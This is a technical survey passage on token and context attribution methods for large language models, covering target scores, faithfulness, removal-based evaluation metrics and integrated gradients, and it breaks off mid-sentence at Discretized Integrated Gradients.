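# Token and context attribution in large language models

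## What it means to attribute a model's output to its input

Token and context attribution is a group of techniques for finding which parts of a language model's input led it to write a particular piece of text. Each technique gives a numerical attribution score to every part of the input under study, which may be as small as a word fragment or as large as a document. A developer might use these scores to check whether a false claim in a summary came from the source document, and a safety researcher might use them to find the line in a prompt that triggered a harmful reply. Most of the techniques were first developed for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of categories, and much of the difficulty comes from applying them to models that generate text.

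### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into these units. It can split "spending" into "sp" and "ending", for example, as Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, a paper on Meta's open-source explanation library. For each token in its vocabulary, the full list of tokens available to it, the model stores an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The model begins any computation by replacing the input tokens with their embeddings. Some attribution methods depend on the fact that an embedding, unlike a word, can change by a small amount.

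The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as a series of additions to the numbers held at every position in the text. Attention blocks add information from earlier positions, and feed-forward blocks add the result of a calculation on the position itself. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the numbers at the last position into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $\ell$ into probabilities:

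$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(\ell_v)}{\sum_{u}\exp(\ell_u)}$$

If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising one logit lowers the probability of every other token, even though the other logits stay the same.

The model now has a probability for every possible next token. It picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the input, and repeats the computation for the next token. This loop is called autoregressive generation. Each token the model generates is an output at one step and part of the input at all later steps.

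### The number that attribution explains

Attribution methods divide up a number, and a paragraph of text is not a number. So the first job is to choose a target score that stands in for the text. The analyst picks the piece of output to explain, which may be one token, a statement or the whole response, and keeps it exactly as the model wrote it. The target score is the log-probability that the model would assign to those same tokens, given the input:

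$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the response of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position $t$. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. For example, a response of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.05 and a log-probability of about −3.0, which is −0.7 from the first token plus −2.3 from the second.

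Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) use this sum as their target in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, and so does the Captum library when a user supplies the text to explain. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) divide it by the number of tokens in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, which changes the scale for any one response but not the order of the sources. They also point out that for a single-token response the formula becomes the log-probability of a predicted class, which researchers had long explained in text classifiers.

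To explain one statement in a longer response, the analyst keeps only the terms for that statement's tokens and treats the preceding part of the response as given. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) named this task context attribution and defined it formally. It divides the input into a query and a context, such as a set of retrieved articles, and splits the context into sources $s_1, \ldots, s_d$. A source can be any subset of the context's tokens, though the paper mostly uses sentences. An attribution method is any function that returns $d$ scores, one per source.

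Holding the response fixed makes it possible to compare inputs. Suppose an experimenter deletes a sentence from the context to see whether it mattered. The model runs on the shortened input but does not write a new answer. In the typical procedure of *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), the model samples a response once, at the start, and the experimenter then feeds the original tokens in one at a time and records the log-probability of each. If the total log-probability falls from −3 to −9 after the deletion, the original response has become about 400 times less probable, so the sentence evidently supported it. A new answer would show what the model writes without the sentence, which *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) treats as a different question.

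Some commercial models return text but no probabilities. For these models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues have the model answer the altered input and measure how similar the new answer is to the old one, for instance by comparing embeddings of the two texts. In their tests, on models that are small and old by today's standards, some of these similarity measures produced explanations close to those based on log-probabilities.

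The choice of target can reverse a conclusion. Miglani and colleagues gave a model a prompt about Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, and scored how each of these details affected the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." A positive score means that the detail made the word more probable than a replacement detail would have. Palm Coast scored 1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These scores add up to −0.07, so treating the three interests as a single target would suggest that the city hardly mattered, even though it made golf much more probable and hiking much less probable.

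Even for a single output token, the attribution depends on which version of the token's score is explained. Nguyen used one method to explain the same tokens three times, from the logit, the log-probability and the probability, and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens. Agreement between the rankings was only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The logit concerns one token alone, while the log-probability and probability also depend on the logits of all the competing tokens. Nguyen tested one method on one fairly small model, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the reason for the disagreement applies to other models and methods.

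### Why generated text is harder to attribute than a label

Walker and Ewetz (2025) observe in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that each step of text generation is a classification, with the vocabulary as the set of labels. Any method for explaining classifiers can therefore explain one generated token. But a sentiment classifier chooses once, between perhaps two or three labels, while a language model chooses at each step from many thousands of tokens, many of which may be reasonable continuations. How an input word explains the chosen token therefore depends on which alternatives that token is compared with.

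The number of steps also complicates attribution. Generating a 300-token response to a 1,000-token prompt involves 300 separate classifications, each with an input one token longer than the last. A complete table of how much every earlier token influenced every response token would have nearly 345,000 entries, so someone has to decide how to condense them into scores that a person can read.

The main difficulty is that the text a model has already generated influences what it generates next. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". In one sense, the three French words before "noir" explain it, because they make an adjective likely at that point. But a reader who wants to know where the meaning came from expects the answer "black". Each answer is correct for a different question. To get the second, the analyst keeps the earlier French words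 in the computation at their real values and scores only the words of the prompt.

Nguyen measured how attribution scores depend on which tokens can receive them, using 120 factual questions and answers of up to 16 tokens from OLMoE, an openly available model. When every earlier token could receive a score, the model's own answer tokens received 29% of the total (counting positive and negative scores alike) and the question received 25%. The system prompt, a block of standing instructions, received 10%, and formatting tokens that carry no content received the remaining 36%. When Nguyen restricted the scores to the prompt, the ranking of the prompt tokens also changed. On average, only a little over half of the five highest-scoring tokens stayed in the top five.

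Attribution scores show which tokens helped to predict the next one, so a high score on the model's own earlier output doesn't rule out the source document as the origin of an error. It is easy to assume that it does, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. For example, a developer investigating a false claim in a summary may see most of the score on the preceding words of the summary and conclude that the document had nothing to do with the error, when the document may still have supplied the false content. If the model introduced the error, the developer would work on how it generates text, but if the document did, the developer would work on the passage responsible.

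Even when only the prompt is scored, some of its influence is indirect, passing through text the model wrote earlier. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, describe an airline's support agent that assures a customer of a full refund from travel insurance. Some turns earlier, the agent had judged the customer eligible based on their stated health reason and a booking record, and the assurance relied on that judgement. An ordinary attribution method, applied once to the whole conversation, gave its highest score to a turn that merely confirmed the cancellation. Tang and colleagues argue that the original sources score low in such cases because the model had already incorporated their content into one of its own turns. Similarly, when a model reasons at length before answering within a single response, the reasoning tokens get most of the score and the evidence behind them gets little,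 as *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes for models that handle images and text.

Pramanik, Bastian and Maliha (2026) write in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that attribution methods fall short partly because most suit encoder models, which process a whole text at once and do not generate text. Most also rely on linear approximations that miss how one generated token affects the next.

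### Contributive and corroborative attribution

"Attribution" has two meanings in this literature, and they can give opposite results for the same sentence. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named them corroborative and contributive attribution in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support a statement. One test they take from earlier work is whether a person would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the statement. An astronomy page that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres corroborates a model's answer of the same figure even if the model never had access to the page.

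Contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused a model to produce a statement. Worledge and colleagues applied the term to documents in the training data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended it to sources in the context. This report uses the term in the second sense, in which a source contributes if the model would have been less likely to write the statement without it.

Corroborative and contributive attribution can give different results when a model misreads a passage. Suppose a report says that a clinical trial enrolled 400 patients and that 40 withdrew, and the model, asked about enrolment, answers that the trial had 40 patients. A search for corroborating sources returns nothing, because no sentence in the report supports the answer. A contributive method returns the sentence about withdrawals, because removing it would make "40" much less probable. That sentence is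 useful to someone trying to correct the error, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a case of this kind to argue for studying contributive attribution separately.

A model may also answer from knowledge it acquired in training even when a retrieved article contains the same fact. The article corroborates the answer. But if the model would have given the same answer without the article, the article contributed nothing, and a contributive method should give it a score near zero.

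### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be convincing without accurately describing the model. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, call an explanation plausible if it fits human reasoning and understanding, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's answer. Faithfulness applies to attribution scores as well as to explanations in words, since scores are also claims about what determined the output.

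Suppose a model labels the review "The movie was boring but visually ok" as negative, and an explanation highlights "boring". Most readers would find this explanation plausible, but it is faithful only if the model relied on that word, which the highlighting alone cannot show. The model might instead have learned to label any review containing "but" as negative. A faithful explanation would then highlight "but", which would look wrong to readers. Deleting "boring" and checking whether the label changes would give some evidence either way.

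Faithfulness also doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on explanations that models give of themselves, points out that an explanation can faithfully reflect how a model reached a wrong answer. In the clinical trial case, the sentence about withdrawals is a poor justification for the answer but a faithful account of its origin. A persuasive explanation that does not reflect what drove the answer is more worrying, because it gives the reader no reason to look further. Admoni and colleagues report that the parts of the input that drive an answer often differ from the parts that the model's own explanation stresses.

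Nobody can observe a model's reasons directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, such as the deletion test above. Each proxy has its own assumptions, and verdicts can therefore vary across tasks and models. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes the validation of faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, had already argued that a yes-or-no standard is probably unrealistically strict and that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Most later work follows this approach and compares methods by how well their scores predict the model's behaviour.

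### Four ways of getting scores

Gradient methods compute how sensitive the target score is to small changes in each input token's embedding. Decomposition methods, such as *DePass* (2025), split the numbers inside the model into portions belonging to different input tokens and follow those portions through the layers to the output. Ablation methods remove, mask or replace parts of the input and measure how much the target score changes. The remaining approach is to ask the model, in ordinary language, which parts of the input mattered to its answer.

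## How attributions are tested by removing text

Attribution methods often give different scores for the same prompt, and no answer key shows which scores are right. An engineer can record every number a model computes, but those numbers do not identify which words mattered. Human annotators could mark the words that justify an answer, but their marks would measure plausibility to people rather than faithfulness to the model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) therefore argue in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* that datasets for testing faithfulness should contain no human labels of important words.

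Researchers instead rely on the deletion test described earlier. They remove the sources that a method ranked highest and check whether the target score falls. The same test works on words that a model names when asked what influenced it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the fall in the target score the top-k log-probability drop:

$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C_{-k}, Q)$$

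Here $R$ is the response, $C$ the context, $Q$ the query, and $C_{-k}$ the context without the $k$ highest-scoring sources. Suppose a response has a log-probability of −0.2 with the full context and −4.1 without the top-ranked sentence. The drop is 3.9 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, so removing the sentence makes the response about $e^{3.9} \approx 49$ times less probable, from 82% to 1.7%. If removing the sentence that another method ranks first causes a drop of only 1 nat, a factor of 2.7, then the first method found the more important sentence.

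### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The ERASER benchmark, a 2020 collection of tests for explanations of text classifiers, introduced a pair of related metrics. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's score $f$ when the experimenter removes the top-ranked tokens $T_k$ from the input $x$. Sufficiency is the fall when the experimenter keeps those tokens and removes everything else:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(T_k)$$

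Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and an attribution method ranks the word "superb" highest. Removing "superb" lowers the probability to 0.30, and this drop of 0.60 is the comprehensiveness. Keeping only "superb" lowers it to 0.85, and this drop of 0.05 is the sufficiency. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good results. Some later papers rescale sufficiency so that higher is better, which makes scores from different papers easy to misread.

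The metrics can also conflict. If the review praised the film twice, removing one word of praise might change nothing, even though that word alone would be enough for a positive label.

### Deletion curves

These metrics require a choice of $k$, and a method that does well at one value may do badly at another. A deletion curve avoids the choice. The experimenter removes tokens step by step, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and records the probability of the response at each step. RISE, named after a 2018 method for explaining image classifiers, is the average probability along this curve. If the top-ranked tokens mattered, the probability falls early and the average is low, so lower is better. Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) adds a penalty when the sizes of the attribution scores do not match the size of the model's reaction:

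$$\text{RISE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k, \qquad \text{MAS} = \text{RISE} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} |p_k - r_k|$$

In these formulas, $p_k$ is the probability of the response after step $k$ of $N$, and $r_k$ is the share of the total attribution that belongs to tokens not yet removed. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prints the formula with the share already removed in place of $r_k$, but the MAS values it reports are too low to have been computed that way.

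Suppose removing four tokens one at a time lowers the probability from 1 to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. The RISE is then 0.1. A method that assigns the tokens 70%, 20%, 10% and 0% of the attribution matches this curve exactly, so its MAS is also 0.1. A method that assigns them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% ranks the tokens in the same order and has the same RISE, but its MAS is 0.25.

Removing one token at a time from a long prompt would take thousands of runs of the model. Pan and colleagues therefore remove about 5% of the input at each step, which takes 20 runs regardless of the prompt's length. *Tracing the Evidence* uses a similar schedule and adds an insertion test, which starts with all the tested tokens removed and restores them in order of rank. If the ranking is faithful, the response should recover quickly.

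### Predicting the effect of random removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which researchers first developed to trace outputs to training data. It tests all the scores, including the middle and bottom of the ranking. The experimenter removes random sets of sources and records the probability of the response each time. For each run, the attribution method's prediction is the sum of the remaining sources' scores. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities, where 1 means that both put the runs in the same order.

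For example, suppose a method gives three sources the scores 2, 1 and 0, and the experimenter tries four sets:

| Sources kept | Predicted effect | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 only | 0 | 0.05 |

The method puts the two middle sets in the wrong order. Each is one rank out of place, so the squared rank differences add up to 2, and the correlation is $1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4(4^2 - 1)} = 0.8$.

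LDS depends only on the order of the predicted and actual changes in score, so a method can have a perfect LDS and still be wrong about how large the changes are. A metric called infidelity does measure their size. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* describes it as the average squared error between the predicted and actual changes. Infidelity depends on the scale of the scores and on how much text the experimenter removes, so it is mainly useful for comparing methods under the same conditions.

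### What takes the place of the removed text

All of these metrics depend on how the experimenter removes text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the tokens. When the sources are whole sentences, the remaining text usually still reads normally, but every later token moves to a new position. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the tokens in place and blocks the model's attention to them. Walker and Ewetz replace sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark where a text stops. Pan and colleagues use padding tokens, which normally fill out short inputs to match longer ones, and *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace.

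Deleting words or replacing them with special tokens can produce out-of-distribution text, meaning text unlike anything in the model's training data. If the response then becomes less probable, the cause may be the unusual input rather than the missing information, an objection that Hooker and colleagues raised in 2019. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh argue that this objection matters more for today's text generators than for older masked language models, which learned by filling in blanks and so saw mask tokens throughout their training.

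They measured the damage on Gemma-2b, a small model from Google, using sentences from film reviews. An altered sentence counted as out-of-distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the share of altered sentences that were out-of-distribution for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, which was trained to follow requests. Each column is a different attribution method for choosing which tokens to remove. Gradient norm ranks tokens by how sharply the output reacts to small changes in them, erasure removes one token at a time, and KernelSHAP fits a simple model to the effects of many random removals.

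| Way of removing tokens | Gradient norm | Erasure | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing them | 19.9% | 32.8% | 81.4% |
| Putting an "unknown" token in their place | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Putting a mask token in their place | 94.8% | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| Setting attention to them to zero | 80.9% | 62.6% | 74.1% |
| Having another model rewrite them | 1.4–8.3% | 1.3–10.9% | 1.7–6.4% |

Erasing tokens produced four times as many out-of-distribution sentences when KernelSHAP chose the tokens as when gradient norm did, so comparing the two methods this way would partly measure how badly each one's choices damaged the text. The number of such sentences also depends on the model. For a copy of Gemma that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh had fine-tuned on the classification task, no removal method made more than 2.3% of sentences out-of-distribution. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) warns for this kind of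 reason against using masking tests to decide which of two models is easier to explain.

One reply to the objection is to retrain the model on text with similar gaps, so that the gaps become familiar. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that the test is then run on a different model from the one in use. Retraining also cannot distinguish an unfaithful explanation from a dataset with redundant clues, because the retrained model may learn to rely on whichever clues are left. Retraining a large model would also be very expensive. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) says practitioners can either retrain the model or check that the altered inputs are not out-of-distribution.

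Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use a second language model to fill the gaps left by removed text. They mask the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest, and the second model replaces them with fluent text intended to change the first model's answer to its second choice. If the answer stays the same, they mask another 10%, up to half the sentence. They rank an attribution method higher if it needs fewer changes to switch the answer. The rankings were largely the same with all three models they tried for filling the gaps, while the other ways of removing text gave quite different rankings.

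On the film reviews, with the fine-tuned Gemma, gradient norm needed changes to about a third of the tokens. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, a more elaborate gradient method, both needed about 45%, no better than choosing tokens at random. The models tested were small. The second model's rewrites also bring in new information, so the test measures the effect of what that model adds as well as what it removes.

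*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* instead averages over every token that could have stood in the gap. It weights each candidate by how probable the model finds it, given the rest of the prompt, and compares the response's probability under the real token with this average:

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{p(R \mid P)}{\sum_{v} p(R \mid P_{\mu \to v})\, p(v \mid P_{-\mu})}$$

Here $P$ is the prompt, $P_{\mu \to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ at position $\mu$, and $P_{-\mu}$ is the prompt with that position left open. If the other words make a token easy to guess, most of the weight in the average falls on the token itself, so its attribution score is close to zero. Deleting the same token, however, might break the grammar and lower the target score sharply. Averaging over the whole vocabulary takes many runs for each token, and the paper applied the method only to models of up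 to about 1.7 billion parameters.

### Metrics that reward large scores

In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed another answer to the out-of-distribution problem, in which tokens are removed at random with probabilities based on their scores. In their sufficiency metric, Soft-NS, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of keeping its embedding, which otherwise becomes zero. In their comprehensiveness metric, Soft-NC, the same token has an 80% chance of losing its embedding. Both metrics measure how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens change, divided by the change when every embedding is zero. Higher values are better for both.

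Huang and Chan (2026) identified a bias in these metrics in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. A method whose scores are larger on average keeps more of the input in the sufficiency test, so it does better even if it ranks the tokens badly. They tested methods on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta. Random scores kept 80 words on average and came second on Soft-NS, with 0.132. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, kept 62 words and came first with 0.138. Three well-known gradient methods kept about 20 words each and scored about 0.09.

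Their corrected metrics, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, make every method keep or remove the same expected share of the tokens, $\pi$. They raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average comes out at $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.49, 0.09 and 0.01 average 0.35. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.5 and keep the same order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

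The correction changed the comparison considerably. On sufficiency, random scores came last of nine methods for both Llama and a second model, Mistral, on the film reviews and on the average of five datasets. Grad-ELLM came seventh on average for both models, and no method was clearly best. On comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM came first on average for both models. However, Huang and Chan chose its number of layers separately for each dataset and model, based on its results on these same metrics, so part of its lead may come from tuning.

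Under the corrected comprehensiveness metric, random scores still beat several real methods on average for both models, and on one set of short film reviews they beat every method for one of the models. On sufficiency, most methods did better than random only when the test kept at least half of the input. Huang and Chan do not know whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

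They also ran the tests with the model's attention frozen at its values for the original input, so the model could not shift its attention to the remaining words. In these tests, Grad-ELLM was no longer best on comprehensiveness for both models. They acknowledge that zeroed embeddings still differ from natural text.

### The circularity objection

Removal tests also seem to favour attribution methods that work by removing text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no method can beat leave-one-out on the top-k log-probability drop when $k$ is 1, because leave-one-out scores each source by the drop its removal causes. Their method, ContextCite, learns its scores from random removals, and the LDS measures how well scores predict the effects of random removals. Huang and Chan note that Value Zeroing, which removes tokens inside the model, should in theory set the upper limit on deletion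 tests that measure changes in probability.

One defense of removal tests is that contributive attribution means finding the sources whose absence would change the response, so a method that measures this directly should do well. This defense only holds when the method and the test remove text in the same way. Leave-one-out with padding tokens may do badly on a test that rewrites the text, so a fair comparison would use more than one way of removing text.

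Removal methods do not always perform best in practice. Pan and colleagues tested leave-one-out on 11 tasks of finding facts and following chains of reasoning. On every task, it had a worse RISE score than information flow routes, a decomposition method that never removes text. The comparison was somewhat unfair to leave-one-out because it scored the input's effect only on the final answer, while RISE also covered the model's reasoning. Removing one sentence at a time also misses the effect of removing several together.

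A metric can also stop being informative once people optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates ways to raise scores on removal-based metrics, particularly sufficiency, and reports that this is easy.

### Planted evidence

Researchers can also test attributions without removing anything, by planting evidence in the input so that they know some of the text a correct answer depends on. In one task from RULER, a benchmark for long inputs, the experimenter inserts sentences into unrelated essays, with each sentence assigning an invented "magic number" to a name, and asks the model for the numbers. In another, the model has to follow a chain of variable assignments scattered through filler text. Because the facts are invented, a model that answers correctly almost certainly used the planted text. Pan and colleagues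 define the recovery rate as the share of planted tokens that appear among the top 10% of tokens in a method's ranking. If the planted text takes up more than a tenth of the input, even a perfect ranking cannot reach 100%.

Recovery and removal tests can rank methods differently. On a chain of four variable assignments, Pan and colleagues' own method, FlashTrace, recovered 76% of the planted tokens, while information flow routes recovered 25%. But information flow routes had a slightly better RISE, 0.102 against 0.110 (lower is better). AttnLRP, another decomposition method, recovered 23% and had a far worse RISE of 0.324. One possible reason is that removing a few tokens, such as the number itself, is enough to change the response, while the recovery rate counts every word of the planted sentences equally.

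The recovery rate is meaningful only when the model used the planted evidence, so Pan and colleagues kept only the cases it answered correctly. That left 66 cases on their HotpotQA task, which hides real reference paragraphs among distractors. Even a correct answer on this task might come from the model's training rather than from the paragraphs. For competition mathematics problems, which have no labelled evidence in the input, Pan and colleagues relied on RISE and MAS.

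## Gradients and integrated gradients on word tokens

Removing a word changes the input a great deal. Gradient methods instead estimate what would happen if the numbers in a token's embedding changed very slightly. The gradient of the target score $F$ with respect to the embedding $x_i$ of token $i$ is a list of sensitivities, one for each of the $d$ numbers in the embedding:

$$\nabla_{x_i} F = \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{i1}}, \ldots, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{id}}\right)$$

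If one of these sensitivities is 0.5, raising the corresponding number by 0.01 raises the target score by about 0.005. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the model, computes the gradient by working backwards from the target score to the input. One forward run and one backward run give the gradients for every token in the prompt, whereas leave-one-out would need a separate run for each token.

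### Reducing the gradient to one number

An embedding in a current model can have thousands of entries, and the gradient has just as many. To get one attribution score per token, the analyst usually takes either the length of the gradient (the gradient norm) or its dot product with the embedding (input-times-gradient):

$$\text{norm}_i = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ij}}\right)^2}, \qquad \text{input-times-gradient}_i = \sum_j x_{ij}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

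Suppose a token's embedding has only two entries, 2 and 1, and the gradient is 0.5 and −1. The gradient's norm is about 1.12, but its dot product with the embedding is $2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times (-1) = 0$. The token looks fairly important by the norm and irrelevant by the dot product.

The norm is never negative, so it cannot show whether a token made the response more or less probable. It also ignores the embedding, so it measures the model's sensitivity at that position rather than the word's contribution. The dot product is signed and estimates how much the target score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant. But positive and negative terms can cancel, as in the example, and the estimate uses a zero vector to represent the absence of a word.

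Because of these differences, a token can rank highest under one method and lowest under another. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, where they trained BERT to classify film reviews. The token "eastwood" scored highest by gradient norm and lowest by input-times-gradient. A developer who suspected that the model relied on names to classify reviews could not tell whether this example supported that suspicion.

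Bastings and colleagues tested which scores to trust by adding invented tokens to reviews and online comments and making those tokens determine the label. Models trained on this data classified at least 99.7% of the altered test examples correctly, while models trained on the original data did no better than chance, so the researchers could be confident about which tokens mattered. How well a method found these tokens depended heavily on details such as whether it used a norm or a dot product and whether it was computed from the logit or the probability.

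### Saturation

A gradient describes the model's behaviour only very close to the actual input. When the target score has levelled off there, the gradient is close to zero even if the input did a lot to raise the score, a problem called saturation.

The function $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ rises with $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the gradient norm and input-times-gradient ($2 \times 0$) are both 0. Yet $f$ goes from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, and $x$ is its only input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use an equivalent form of this function in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to argue that plain gradients are unsuitable for attribution.

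Language models have a similar flat region where they are confident. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. It is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. Scores for the whole prompt shrink accordingly, even if one sentence in the prompt made the model confident.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed adding up the gradients along a path instead of taking one gradient at the end. The path starts at a baseline $x'$, an input meant to contain no information, and runs in a straight line to the real input $x$. The integrated gradient for entry $j$ of token $i$ is:

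$$\text{IG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - x'_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

A token's score is the sum of the attributions of its embedding entries. For $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average along the path is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance from baseline to input gives $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals $f(2) - f(0)$.

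For a real model nobody can solve the integral exactly, so software averages the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\text{IG}_{ij}(x) \approx (x_{ij} - x'_{ij})\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

With five points in the simple case, $x$ takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, so the estimate is $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. With 25 points it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues used 20 to 300 points, so the method takes 20 to 300 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

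The simple case also illustrates completeness:

$$\sum_{i,j} \text{IG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

If a response has a log-probability of −0.2 with the real prompt and −6.2 with the baseline, the token scores should add up to 6. Any gap between their sum and 6 comes from the numerical approximation, so its size shows whether the approximation uses enough points. Sanyal and Ren (2021) measured this gap on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*. It fell from 8.1% with 10 points to 0.7% with 300. But the extra points did not improve the scores on a removal test, which suggests that a modest number was enough for that model.

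Completeness fixes the total but not how it is divided among the tokens. Sundararajan and colleagues note that many other paths from the baseline to the input also satisfy completeness. They chose the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. Even so, the scores can be surprising. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because raising $x_2$ makes no difference anywhere along the line. Shapley values, which average over every order of adding the inputs, give each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

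### Why words suit the method badly

A photograph at half brightness is still a photograph, and a black image is a reasonable stand-in for no image, but neither idea carries over to text. The point halfway between the embeddings of "good" and a padding token corresponds to no word. The model was trained only on embeddings of real tokens, so its gradients there may be a poor guide to how it handles language. The out-of-distribution objection to deletion tests therefore also applies to integrated gradients.

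Choosing a baseline is also difficult. Candidates include a vector of zeros, the average embedding, and the embeddings of the padding, unknown and mask tokens. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested zeros for text. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), integrated gradients with a zero baseline showed no discernible pattern, and the researchers suspected that the baseline was the cause. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) objects to the padding token because its untrained embedding could happen to lie close to that of a meaningful word. The mask token, which models like BERT learn to treat as a missing word, should favour no particular word.

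One test of a baseline is whether the model's output for it is close to zero, because then the scores describe the input alone. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) applied this test in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*. The mask baseline gave an output of 0.05 at 25 tokens and 0.07 at 100 tokens, while the padding baseline gave 0.80 and 1.12. For a single token, the outputs were 1.36 for mask and 1.40 for padding. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared zero, mask, padding and average baselines and chose the zero baseline, although the mask baseline was also among the better ones.

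This test makes sense for a classifier's output but not for the log-probability of generated text. A log-probability of zero means that the model is certain of the response, whereas an uninformative prompt should leave it uncertain.

### Discretized Integrated Gradients: a path through real words

Sanyal and Ren replaced the straight line with a path that stays close to the embeddings of actual words. In their method, Discretized Integrated Gradients (DIG), the points $x^1, \ldots, x^m$ can be unevenly spaced, and the score adds up the gradient at each point times the distance to the next:

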